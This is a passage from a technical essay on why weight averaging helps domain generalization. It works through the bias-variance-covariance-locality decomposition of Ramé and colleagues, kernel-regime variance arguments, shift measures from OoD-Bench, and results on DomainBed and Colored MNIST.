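Ballas and Diou give a counterexample showing that a small Hessian trace does not guarantee a small alignment term, or vice versa. With quadratic losses, one can choose the curvature and the slopes independently. So for any number $M$, some problem has a Hessian trace below $1/M$ and an alignment term (apart from its factor $1/2K$) above $M$, and another has the reverse. Flatness alone therefore gives no bound on the excess loss, even for quadratic losses.

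The theorem requires positive curvature in every direction, but deep networks typically have many directions with almost none, and these make the inverse Hessian enormous. It also neglects terms of order $K^{-3/2}$. With the three source domains of most DomainBed tests, $K^{-3/2}$ is 0.19, compared with 0.33 for the $1/K$ that it keeps. Flatness helps in the theorem only because of the added noise. At $\sigma=0$ only the alignment term remains, and sharper minima are better.

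Their experiments used a larger network pretrained with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Their optimizer, SAGE, perturbs the weights much as SAM does but evens out the strength of the perturbation across directions. It also adds noise to the update when the domains' gradients disagree. On the same five datasets, its average accuracy was 78.9, against 75.5 for ERM, 76.2 for SAM and 77.1 for an earlier method of theirs that targets gradient agreement. This suggests that seeking flatness alone misses some achievable accuracy, but it is weak evidence that flatness and gradient alignment are both necessary. On OfficeHome, removing the noise, the only part of SAGE aimed at alignment, lowered accuracy only from 87.1 to 86.8. Ballas and Diou describe the connection between the optimizer and the theorem as "motivational rather than formal".

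Ballas and Diou did not analyse weight averaging or include any averaging method in their comparison, but their formula implies that averaging can reduce the curvature term. If $M$ members all equal $\hat\theta$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their average has noise of variance $\sigma^2/M$, so the curvature term shrinks by a factor of $M$. At curvature 40 and $\sigma = 0.1$, ten members reduce it from 0.2 to 0.02. Moving to the minimum with curvature 4 would give the same reduction, but averaging leaves the curvature unchanged and gains only by cancelling variation between members. Checkpoints of a single run are not independent, so their gain would be smaller. The alignment term does not change, because all the members learned from the same source domains.

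## The bias-variance-covariance-locality decomposition

Averaging $M$ members divides their variance by $M$ only if the members are independent. In practice, the members of a weight average share source data, a pretrained starting point and sometimes an entire training run, so they make some of the same errors. Ramé and colleagues derived a formula for the expected target error of a weight average that accounts for these shared errors. The derivation starts from the standard split of squared error into bias and variance, extends it to prediction ensembles, and replaces the ensemble with a weight average.

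### Bias and variance over training runs

Ramé and colleagues describe a training run by a learning procedure $l=\{d,c\}$, where $d$ is the sample of source data and $c$ covers everything else that can vary, such as the initialization, hyperparameters, batch order and number of steps. The procedure produces weights $\theta(l)$, with which the network outputs $f(x,\theta(l))$ for an image $x$. The mean of this output over all procedures is $\bar f(x)$. The theory uses squared error and assumes noise-free labels, so each target image has one correct output $y$.

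The error of one network on one image is $f-y=(f-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$. Squaring this and taking the mean over procedures gives

$$\mathbb E_l\big[(f(x,\theta(l))-y)^2\big]=\underbrace{(y-\bar f(x))^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_l\big[(f(x,\theta(l))-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{var}}.$$

The cross term $2(\bar f-y)\,\mathbb E_l[f-\bar f]$ vanishes because the deviations of $f$ from its mean $\bar f$ average to zero. If the correct output is 1 and the networks' outputs have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared bias is 0.09, the variance is 0.04 and the expected error is 0.13. The identity holds for any image, including one from a domain the procedure never used, so averaging it over the target domain gives the expected target error of a single network.

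### Averaging predictions

The same split applies to the prediction ensemble $f_{\text{ENS}}(x)=\frac1M\sum_m f(x,\theta_m)$. If all members come from the same distribution of procedures, they have the same mean output $\bar f$, and so does the ensemble. Its bias therefore equals that of a single network.

The variance does change. The squared deviation of the ensemble contains $M$ products of a member's deviation with itself and $M(M-1)$ products of two different members' deviations. The mean of a product of the second kind is the covariance,

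$$\text{cov}(x)=\mathbb E_{l,l'}\big[(f(x,\theta(l))-\bar f(x))(f(x,\theta(l'))-\bar f(x))\big],$$

so the variance of the ensemble is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\big[M\,\text{var}(x)+M(M-1)\,\text{cov}(x)\big]=\frac1M\text{var}(x)+\frac{M-1}{M}\text{cov}(x).$$

If the members are independent, their covariance is zero and the ensemble's variance is $M$ times smaller than a single network's. If their outputs are identical, their covariance equals their variance and the ensemble does no better than a single network. Ueda and Nakano published this result in 1996, and Ramé and colleagues take it from that paper and a 2005 paper by Brown and colleagues.

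### From predictions to weights

To connect the ensemble to the averaged weights $\theta_{\text{WA}}=\frac1M\sum_m\theta_m$, Ramé and colleagues write $\Delta_m=\theta_m-\theta_{\text{WA}}$ for each member's displacement from the average and expand the member's output around the average:

$$f(x,\theta_m)=f(x,\theta_{\text{WA}})+\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_{\text{WA}})^\top\Delta_m+O(\|\Delta_m\|^2).$$

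The displacements sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel in the mean over members, and

$$f_{\text{ENS}}(x)-f(x,\theta_{\text{WA}})=O(\Delta^2),\qquad\Delta=\max_m\|\Delta_m\|.$$

Suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$ and output $\theta^2$, and two members have weights 0.9 and 1.1. Their mean output is 1.01, and the output at their mean weight is 1. With weights of 0.95 and 1.05, the gap shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0025, so halving the distance between the weights divides the gap by four.

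The losses of the weight average and the ensemble therefore also differ by $O(\Delta^2)$. Combining this with the ensemble formula gives Proposition 1 of Ramé and colleagues:

$$\mathbb E\,[\mathcal E_T(\theta_{\text{WA}})]=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim T}\Big[\text{bias}^2(x,y)+\frac1M\text{var}(x)+\frac{M-1}{M}\text{cov}(x)\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The expectation on the left is over the joint draw of all $M$ procedures, and $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected value of $\Delta^2$. The last term, locality, is small when the members lie close together. Domain shift affects the bias and the variance. Ramé and colleagues argue that correlation shift raises the bias and covariate shift raises the variance.

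### The gain over an average member

Lemma 3 of Ramé and colleagues subtracts the expected error of a single network from Proposition 1. The bias cancels, leaving

$$\mathbb E\,[\mathcal E_T(\theta_{\text{WA}})]-\mathbb E\,[\mathcal E_T(\theta(l))]=-\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim T}\big[\text{var}(x)-\text{cov}(x)\big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The covariance of two identically distributed quantities cannot exceed their variance (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality), so apart from the locality term, a weight average is at least as good in expectation as its average member.

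Suppose the squared bias is 0.10 and the variance is 0.08, so a single network has an expected error of 0.18. With 20 members and a covariance of 0.05, the error of the average is $0.10+0.08/20+0.95\times0.05=0.1515$, and with a covariance of 0.02 it is 0.123. The table leaves out the locality term.

| Members | Error, covariance 0.05 | Error, covariance 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
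| 2 | 0.165 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.132 |
| 20 | 0.1515 | 0.123 |
| 60 | 0.1505 | 0.121 |
| No limit | 0.150 | 0.120 |

The error can also be written as $\text{bias}^2+\text{cov}+(\text{var}-\text{cov})/M$. Adding members reduces only the last term, so the squared bias and the covariance remain however many are added. Two members give half of the possible gain, five give four fifths, and twenty give 95%. After that, lowering the covariance helps much more. Going from 20 to 60 members at a covariance of 0.05 lowers the error by 0.001, while reducing the covariance to 0.02 with 20 members lowers it by 0.0285. This is the argument for DiWA's separate runs with different hyperparameters.

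DiWA's results allow a rough check. Starting from a linear probe, it averaged 67.1 on the five DomainBed datasets with 5 runs, 67.6 with 20 and 68.0 with 60. If accuracy followed the factor $(M-1)/M$, the half point gained between 5 and 20 runs would imply a gain of only 0.1 between 20 and 60, not 0.4. Ramé and colleagues attribute the better result with 60 runs mainly to the larger number of runs, and mention as a further reason that these runs used three different splits of the source images. By their formula, the splits are the likelier explanation, because they should lower the covariance. Noise could account for part of these small differences.

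The example holds the bias and variance fixed while the covariance falls, which is hard to do in practice. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trained ensembles of networks with either 20 or 100 hidden units each on MNIST digits. The smaller networks disagreed more, but their ensemble was worse because each network had a higher bias and variance. Wood and colleagues conclude that one should not simply maximize diversity. A training change that lowers the covariance can raise the other terms by more.

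### One average and one dataset

Proposition 1 gives an expectation over many repetitions of the whole experiment, including new draws of the source data, but in practice there is only one dataset and one weight-averaged model.

Krogh and Vedelsby showed in the 1990s that, for any single set of members, the squared error of the averaged prediction equals the members' mean squared error minus the mean squared distance of their predictions from the average. Suppose three members output 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 where the correct output is 1. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.22. Their average, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16. The difference, 0.06, is the spread of the three outputs, measured as their mean squared distance from 0.6. The expected value of this spread is $\frac{M-1}{M}(\text{var}-\text{cov})$, so Lemma 3 is the same identity averaged over repetitions. For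 a prediction ensemble with squared error, the error of the averaged prediction therefore never exceeds the members' mean error, and one can measure the gap without labels.

Working with only one dataset also changes what the terms mean. DiWA's runs share only their source images, pretrained weights and initial last layer. If these are held fixed, the runs are independent and their covariance is zero. The original covariance becomes part of the bias, because the mean output of networks trained on this dataset differs from the mean over all datasets. With the numbers above, a squared bias of 0.10, variance of 0.08 and covariance of 0.05 become a squared bias of 0.15, variance of 0.03 and covariance of zero. The error is still 0.18 for a single network and 0.1515 for an average of 20.

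Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, prove more generally that, for a family of losses that includes squared error and cross-entropy, estimates that hold part of the randomness fixed overstate the bias and understate the variance by the same amount. They checked this by dividing CIFAR-10 into 50 parts of 1,000 images, and separately into 20 parts of 2,500, and training networks on each part. These independent training sets gave them the true bias and variance for training sets of each size. The estimates from fixed training sets were wrong in the predicted direction.

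So the claim that "averaging reduces variance but not bias" depends on what counts as random. This choice changes the labels on the terms but not the total error or the floor. Ramé and colleagues average over datasets in their decomposition, but hold the source data and initialization fixed when they argue that variance grows with covariate shift. In the example, the variance in that argument would be 0.03, not 0.08.

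### Checkpoints as identically distributed members

The formula assumes that all members have the same distribution. This holds for DiWA's uniform average, whose runs draw their hyperparameters independently from one distribution. It does not hold for SWAD or the moving average, because a checkpoint from step 1,000 has had less training than one from step 5,000.

Ramé and colleagues solve this by numbering the checkpoints in random order. Each member is then equally likely to be any of the $M$ checkpoints, so all members have the same distribution. Reordering them does not change the mean of the weights, so the formula applies to the original averaged network.

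The random numbering is valid, but it changes what the variance measures. Suppose every run gives the same two checkpoints, an early one that outputs 0.6 and a late one that outputs 0.8, and the correct output is 1. The averaged prediction is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. After the random numbering, the squared bias is 0.09, the variance is 0.01 and the covariance is −0.01, because if one member is the early checkpoint, the other has to be the late one. The formula correctly gives $0.09+0.005-0.005=0.09$, and Lemma 3 correctly gives a gain of 0.01 over the average checkpoint. But no random error has cancelled. The variance comes only from the progress made between the two checkpoints, and the late checkpoint alone has an error of 0.04, less than half that of the averaged prediction.

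The trick is also unnecessary, because the ensemble formula has a general form for members with different distributions, which uses their squared mean bias, mean variance and mean covariance. In this example it gives a squared bias of 0.09 and no variance or covariance. So for single-run averaging, a positive difference between variance and covariance is not enough to show that averaging cancels random errors, because part of that difference can come from drift during training. The drift matters less in SWAD, which leaves out the early checkpoints, than in the moving average.

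### Squared loss and classification

Ramé and colleagues derive the formula for squared error "for simplicity", but they train with cross-entropy and report accuracy. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), squared error is the only loss known to have an exact decomposition with a covariance term.

For cross-entropy, Wood and colleagues show a slightly different exact formula, in which the expected loss of an ensemble equals its members' average bias plus their average variance minus a diversity term. This term measures how far the members' predictions lie from the combined one. The formula holds only if the ensemble averages the members' logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. The expansion around $\theta_{\text{WA}}$ applies to any smooth output, including logits, so a weight average approximates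 this kind of ensemble, and a cross-entropy version of Proposition 1 should hold with the same locality condition.

Ensembles more often average probabilities, which Gupta and colleagues prove can raise or lower the bias under cross-entropy. In their experiments with residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding members lowered the bias but lowered the variance much more. Ensembles whose members differed in depth, width or training hyperparameters had lower bias and higher variance than ensembles that varied only the random seed. DiWA also varies hyperparameters, so under cross-entropy some of its gain could come from lower bias. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments tested prediction ensembles without domain shift. The expansion cannot show whether this happens, because averaging logits and averaging probabilities differ only at second order in the distance between members,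 and the locality term already includes differences of that size.

The larger problem is that averaging can lower accuracy even when it reduces squared error. For example, three independent members might classify an image with two possible classes, each picking the right one with probability 0.4. If each member puts all its probability on one class, averaging their outputs amounts to a majority vote. The vote is right with probability $3\times0.4^2\times0.6+0.4^3=0.352$, so averaging lowers the expected accuracy from 40% to 35.2%, while the expected squared error falls from 0.60 to 0.44. If each member were right with probability 0.6, the vote would be right with probability 0.648.

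Disagreement between members therefore raises accuracy on images that most members get right and can lower it on images that most get wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that, under the error rate, the gain from combining members depends on the label as well as their predictions, whatever rule is used to combine them. The formula can still be a good guide to accuracy when the members are right on most images, as they are on PACS at 85%. It is less reliable on target domains like those in TerraIncognita, where a single network is right about half the time.

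### The selected network and the size of the locality term

Lemma 3 compares the average's error with the mean error of its members, which is the expected error of a randomly chosen member. Nobody would deploy a randomly chosen run, and DomainBed's ERM baseline is the run that validation selects. In the example with a covariance of 0.05, the average improves on the mean error of its members by 0.0285. It would improve on a validation-selected network with an error of 0.16 by only 0.0085, and it would be slightly worse than one with an error of 0.15.

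How much this matters depends on how well source validation accuracy predicts target accuracy. Where it predicts poorly, the selected network is not much better than a random one, and Lemma 3 describes the benchmark comparison fairly well. With a random last layer on TerraIncognita, DiWA's uniform average of 20 runs scored 48.9, only 0.6 above the selected ERM run, because a few bad runs pulled it down. The greedy variant, which can leave such runs out, scored 50.5. On OfficeHome, the uniform average was 3.6 points above the selected run and half a point above the greedy variant. Lemma 3 compares the average with a mean that includes the bad runs, so it can give a large gain where the benchmark shows almost none.

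The locality term is also a weak point. The notation $O(\bar\Delta^2)$ means the term is at most some constant times the squared distance when the distance is small. The constant depends on how strongly the network's output curves as the weights change, and Ramé and colleagues give no value for it, so one cannot tell whether the term is negligible next to a gain of 0.0285. Moving the members closer together does not help shrink the term relative to the gain, because their outputs also become more alike and the gain shrinks with the squared distance too.

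### Later uses

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, apply the decomposition to language models. They fine-tuned five copies of each of three small Qwen models, each copy on a different kind of task, such as mathematics, code or safety. They merged the five copies at eight points in training, from a quarter to five times the amount that gave the lowest validation loss. Plain averaging worked best with undertrained copies, and its mean accuracy on four of the tasks was 14 to 23 points lower at the longest training. Merging with TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts among the rest before averaging, worked best with overtrained copies.

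Kozodoi and colleagues explain this by plotting the terms of the decomposition against training time. Bias fell with longer training, while variance and covariance rose. With five experts, the formula gives the variance a weight of one fifth and the covariance four fifths, so a rising covariance could explain why plain averaging got worse. But the formula assumes that the experts are identically distributed, and these experts learned different tasks. A mathematics expert and a code expert differ systematically on a mathematics problem, and Kozodoi and colleagues count this difference as variance because they define variance as how much the experts' predictions differ. The formula also describes a plain mean, which TIES does not compute. They call their account "an explanatory hypothesis rather than a proven mechanism".

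They also cite a 2026 preprint as an analysis of model soups through this decomposition. It is a version of a journal article by Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2025), *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images*, about photographs of festivals, crafts and performances in the Mekong Delta. The article discusses bias and variance only in words, without estimating either, and has no locality term. It neither extends nor corrects the decomposition, and it does not cite the DiWA paper. Unlike the original model soups, its soups average checkpoints of a single run.

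Their best soup raised test accuracy from 71.43% to 72.36%, which is seven more correct images out of 749. This comparison is at least stricter than Lemma 3's, since they chose the single checkpoint by its score on the test set. They also argue that soups reduce variance more than averaging predictions does, because soups combine more varied checkpoints. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of the models' predictions, in which the individual checkpoints are spread out and both kinds of average lie near the centre. An average of spread-out points always lies near their centre, so the map does not distinguish the two methods. By Proposition 1, the two methods have the same variance up to the locality term if they average the same checkpoints.

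*The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), on merging medical-imaging models from different hospitals, misstates the formula as squared bias plus variance minus covariance plus locality. This gets the sign of the covariance term wrong and omits the factors of $M$. In the example above, it would give an error of 0.13 at a covariance of 0.05 and 0.16 at 0.02, so the error would fall as members' mistakes became more alike. The minus sign is correct for the diversity term of Wood and colleagues, which grows as members disagree.

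*A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) measures the bias and variance of the merged network using the cross-entropy version of the bias-variance decomposition. For each training set size, it draws 20 sets, trains and merges networks on each, and compares the merged networks' predictions. Each merged network combines two image tasks, such as satellite photographs and traffic signs. Because the method treats the merged network as a single predictor, it needs no locality term and no assumption about how the members are distributed. It also has no covariance term, so it cannot show how much of a merged network's accuracy comes from disagreement between its members.

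## Which kinds of shift averaging should help with

The decomposition holds for any target domain, so on its own it does not predict where averaging will help. To get a prediction, Ramé and colleagues link its terms to the two kinds of shift. They argue that correlation shift raises the bias, which averaging leaves unchanged, while covariate shift raises the variance, which averaging divides by the number of members. They support these links with two propositions. Their slides for the paper list Colored MNIST and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, as cases of large bias and small variance, and OfficeHome and PACS as cases of small bias and large variance.

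### Bias and correlation shift

Let $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the correct outputs for an image $x$ in the source and target domains, and let $\mathcal X_S$ and $\mathcal X_T$ be the sets of images that the two domains can produce. Proposition 2 assumes that the mean network $\bar f$ comes within a small $\epsilon$ of the correct output on every source image. The squared bias on the target domain is then

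$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim T}[\text{bias}^2]=\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\cap\mathcal X_S}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{correlation shift}}+\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal X_T\setminus\mathcal X_S}(f_T-\bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx}_{\text{support mismatch}}+O(\epsilon).$$

The proof separates the target images that the source domain can also produce from those it cannot. On the shared images, the error of the mean network is $(f_T-f_S)+(f_S-\bar f)$, and the assumption makes $f_S-\bar f$ negligible. On the other images, nothing constrains $\bar f$ to be close to the correct output, so the proof leaves the error unsimplified.

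Suppose 20% of the target images also occur in the source domain, but their label changes from 0 to 1. If the mean network still predicts 0 on these images and has a squared error of 0.1 on the other 80%, the squared bias is $0.2+0.08=0.28$, however many members the average has.

Ramé and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for DiWA and SWAD but less so for the moving average, which includes checkpoints from before the network has fitted the data.

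The support-mismatch term weakens the claim, because it comes from covariate shift. When the target domain in PACS is sketches, the training domains are photos, paintings and cartoons, which contain no pencil sketches. Nearly all the bias then falls under support mismatch, which the proposition does not bound. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the term and cite an earlier result that no learner can remove this error without further assumptions. They argue that a good pretrained network reduces it by giving images from different domains overlapping features. That may be true, but then the "small bias" on PACS is an assumption about pretraining and does not follow from the proposition.

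### Variance and covariate shift

Proposition 3 concerns the variance that remains when the source images, the target images and the initialization are fixed. It assumes the kernel regime, where the network is so wide that training barely moves its weights. The output is then nearly linear in the weights, and training amounts to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between images, the neural tangent kernel $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x')$. Two images are similar if the same weight changes affect the output on both.

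For the variance, Ramé and colleagues use the formula for a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, after conditioning on the source data:

$$\text{var}(x)=K(x,x)-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x),$$

where $X$ stands for the $n_S$ source images. $K(x,x)$ is the variance before any data, and the source images reduce it more if they resemble $x$. To simplify the inverse, Ramé and colleagues assume that $K(x_S,x_S)$ has the same value $\lambda_S$ for every source image and that any two different source images have a similarity of at most $\epsilon$, far below $\lambda_S$. The matrix $K(X,X)$ is then almost diagonal, and

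$$\text{var}(x)\approx K(x,x)-\frac{1}{\lambda_S}\sum_{x_S\in X}K(x,x_S)^2.$$

With $K(x,x)=\lambda_S=1$, a target image that has a similarity of 0.8 to one source image and none to the others has a variance of 0.36. At a similarity of 0.3 the variance is 0.91, and an image that resembles no source image has a variance of 1. Averaging over the target images $X_T$ gives Proposition 3:

$$\mathbb E_{x\in X_T}[\text{var}(x)]=\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\text{MMD}^2(X,X_T)+\lambda_T-\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\beta_T+O(\epsilon).$$

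The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two sets of images. Its square is the mean of $K^2$ within the source set plus the mean within the target set, minus twice the mean across the two. $\lambda_T$ is the mean of $K(x,x)$ over the target images, and $\beta_T$ is the mean of $K^2$ between different target images. For a given target set, the variance is therefore higher when the source images are further from it. Changing the target set also changes $\lambda_T$ and $\beta_T$, so the distance alone does not determine which of two target domains has the higher variance.

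The main difficulty is that this formula does not describe the randomness that Proposition 3 leaves free. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from a known expression for an infinitely wide network trained to convergence on squared error:

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(f_0(X)-Y\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network and $Y$ the source labels. With the data and the initialization fixed, nothing on the right-hand side can vary, so every run ends at the same function and the variance is zero.

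Real runs also differ in batch order and stopping time, but in the kernel regime these differences do not explain why Proposition 3 gives the highest variance for the most distant images. Each gradient step changes the output at $x$ by a sum of terms proportional to the similarities $K(x,x_S)$. If a target image resembles no source image, gradient steps leave its output at $f_0(x)$ in every run, so batch order and stopping time cause no variance there. Weight decay and dropout could still cause some variation, but the formula does not describe that either.

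In this theory, variance that grows with distance comes from random initialization. If $k$ is the covariance of the untrained networks' outputs, the variance over initializations is

$$k(x,x)+K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}k(X,X)K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x)-2K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}k(X,x).$$

An image that resembles no source image keeps its full initial variance $k(x,x)$. The expression matches the Gaussian-process formula only if $k$ equals $K$, which is not true of standard networks. He et al. make them match by adding a random, untrainable function to each member. Zanger, Wu et al. (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, also note that the spread of ordinary ensembles has no such Bayesian interpretation. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) traces the variance of wide ensembles to two sources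 of noise in the initialization. Members of a weight average get no variance from either source, because they share their pretrained weights and usually their initial last layer. The theory therefore fits prediction ensembles of independently initialized networks much better than DiWA or SWAD.

The near-diagonal kernel causes another problem. A new image from a source domain comes from the same distribution as the training images. If no two training images are similar, the new image almost certainly resembles none of them, so its variance is already close to the maximum. With inputs scaled so that $K(x,x)$ is constant, a domain shift could not raise the variance much further. The assumption that simplifies the formula therefore removes nearly all of the difference between source and target that the formula should explain.

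Ramé and colleagues sketch a more realistic version in which the kernel has blocks of similar images, but leave the proof to future work. If a block contains ten source images with similarity 0.9 to each other, the Gaussian-process formula gives a variance of 0.11 for a new image with similarity 0.9 to all ten, and 0.90 for one with similarity 0.3. So the intuition that predictions vary more far from the data still holds, although Proposition 3 does not establish it. Ramé and colleagues also cite empirical work on "underspecification", in which networks with the same accuracy on source data behave differently under shift. This evidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on the kernel regime.

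A higher variance also does not guarantee a larger gain, because the gain depends on the variance minus the covariance, and Proposition 3 does not cover the covariance. Suppose a shift doubles the variance from 0.08 to 0.16. If the covariance rises from 0.05 to 0.13, the gain stays the same, but if it rises only to 0.07, the gain triples. This matters less for separate runs, because their covariance is zero once the data and starting point are fixed. Checkpoints of one run share their hyperparameters and most of their updates, so their errors on a distant target may well grow together.

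### Which datasets have which shift

The claim is testable only if one can tell which shift a dataset has. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, proposed a way to measure this, and Ramé and colleagues took the terms "diversity shift" and "correlation shift" from them. Ye and colleagues consider features $z$ of an image that do not determine its label, such as the colour of an aeroplane. With densities $p(z)$ in the training data and $q(z)$ in the test data, they define

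$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\sum_y|p(y|z)-q(y|z)|\,dz.$$

$\mathcal S$ contains the features that only one of the two datasets has, and $\mathcal T$ contains those that both have. Each measure lies between 0 and 1. To estimate them, Ye and colleagues train a small network to predict which domain an image and its label came from. They then estimate the densities of the network's learned features and compute the integrals numerically.

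| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in different surroundings) | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renderings of ImageNet classes) | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected ImageNet test set) | 0.01 | 0.49 |
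| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Ramé and colleagues cite these measurements for all five datasets in the averaging debate, but the measurements cover only four. Ye and colleagues describe VLCS as a diversity-shift dataset without measuring it. The numbers are also rough. When Ye and colleagues repeated the PACS estimate with other networks, several values exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1, and one reached 2.7. ImageNet-V2 looks just like ImageNet to a person, yet it scores almost as high on correlation shift as Colored MNIST.

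Ramé and colleagues treat diversity shift as another name for covariate shift, but the definitions differ. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls diversity shift a generalization of covariate shift. Ye and colleagues' measure of diversity shift counts only features that are missing from one of the datasets. When features are missing in this way, Proposition 2 allows a large support-mismatch bias. The diversity shift score of 0.81 for PACS therefore does not show that variance dominates there.

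The two papers also use the term "correlation shift" differently. Ye and colleagues assume that one labelling rule holds in both domains, so $f_S=f_T$ and the correlation-shift term of Proposition 2 is zero. The domains differ in how often certain combinations occur. In their version of NICO, animals on snow or on a beach make up 60 of the 1,640 training images of animals, but 180 of the 200 test images. If the mean network gets exactly these animals wrong, with a squared error of 1, its error on animals is 0.04 in training and 0.90 in the test. The bias is large because the network fails on rare source images, which the assumption behind Proposition 2 rules out. Ramé and colleagues' more general version drops that assumption and includes the source bias, weighted by how often each image occurs in the target. Correlation shift can therefore raise the bias on datasets like NICO, but through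 this weighted source bias rather than the correlation-shift term of Proposition 2.

### The Colored MNIST test

In Colored MNIST the correct output for a given image does change between domains. The designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits so that the colour matches the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of the images, depending on the domain. If the shape and colour of a digit both indicate class 1, the probability of class 1 is 0.96 in the 90% domain and 0.25 in the 10% domain.

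Ramé and colleagues tested averaging on this dataset with the small convolutional network that DomainBed uses for MNIST. They selected models in two ways, by accuracy on the source domains and by accuracy on the target domain, because a network that relies on colour scores well on source data. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the IRM row comes from DomainBed. IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source domain.

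| Method | 90% target | 80% target | 10% target | Mean | Mean, source selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5 | 74.1 | 21.5 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Moving average | 68.8 | 72.1 | 10.2 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| Prediction ensemble, 20 runs | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| DiWA, uniform, 20 runs | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| DiWA, greedy | 71.9 | 73.6 | 21.5 | 55.7 | 51.4 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 | 52.0 |

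Only the 10% target is a real test of correlation shift. The source domains are then the 90% and 80% domains, where colour predicts the label 85% of the time and shape at most 75%, so the network learns colour and gets about 10% right on the target. With either of the other targets, the 10% domain is among the sources, colour predicts the label no better than chance, and the network has to learn shape. With source selection, every method, including IRM, scores about 10% on the 10% target, so the means over the targets all lie near 51 and are little use for judging any method.

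With target selection, averaging did worse than ERM, which the decomposition does not predict. Bias can stop an average from improving on its members, but it cannot make it worse than the average member. The uniform DiWA average is 4.9 points below ERM, and about three quarters of that gap comes from the 10% target, where selection is the likely cause. ERM's score is the best of 20 runs as judged on target labels, and the runs apparently varied in how much they relied on colour. The uniform average and the ensemble combine all 20 runs, so there is nothing to select. Greedy DiWA can use the target labels to keep only good runs, and it matched ERM. The moving average also had 20 runs to choose from but still scored 10.2, perhaps because averaging along each run removed the fluctuations that made a few final networks better. With source selection, which cannot use target labels to pick lucky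 runs, ERM scored 10.3 on this target and uniform DiWA 10.6.

The rest of the gap comes from the two easier targets. On the 90% target, uniform DiWA scored 2.4 points below ERM, but the ensemble of the same 20 runs scored only 0.5 points below. An ensemble does not need its members to be close in weight space, so the difference suggests that the runs are too far apart to average well. This would not be surprising, because this small network has no pretrained weights to keep the runs together. The moving average is also hurt by its early checkpoints.

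The failure on the 10% target is consistent with the variance account, since members that all rely on colour make the same mistakes. It is not evidence against the flatness account, because the bound of Cha and colleagues does not cover correlation shift. Colored MNIST is an extreme case. Ye and colleagues found that IRM doubled ERM's accuracy on it, from 29.9 to 60.2, but scored below ERM on CelebA (85.4 against 87.2) and only 1.2 points above it on NICO, well within the error bars. Ramé and colleagues did not test averaging on either of these more realistic datasets, but other work has found that averaging does not eliminate reliance on spurious features or fix low accuracy on the worst-served group.

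### Whether the gain grows with the shift

If covariate shift raises the variance that averaging can cancel, averaging should help more under shift than without it. Cha and colleagues made this comparison on PACS by splitting the source images into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

| PACS | ERM | SWAD | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source images | 96.6 | 97.7 | 1.1 | 32% |
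| Target domain | 85.3 | 87.1 | 1.8 | 12% |

SWAD gained more points under shift than without it, as the variance account predicts if the variance grows faster than the covariance. Cha and colleagues' conjecture that flat minima help more under shift also predicts this, though their theorem lowers the bound equally in both cases. The evidence for a larger gain is weak, because the difference of 0.7 points has a standard error of almost 0.5, calculated from the reported standard errors.

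The share of errors removed is more of a problem for both accounts. Under the variance account, this share is the part of the error that averaging can cancel, and it fell under shift. In the sliding-parabola picture of the flatness account, dividing the curvature by some factor removes the same fraction of the excess loss however large the displacement is. The share should therefore be the same with and without shift, at least if displacement caused all of the errors. The shift added 11.3 points of error to ERM, and SWAD's extra gain recovered only 0.7 of them. Most of the added error must be something that neither cancelling variation nor flattening the minimum removes.

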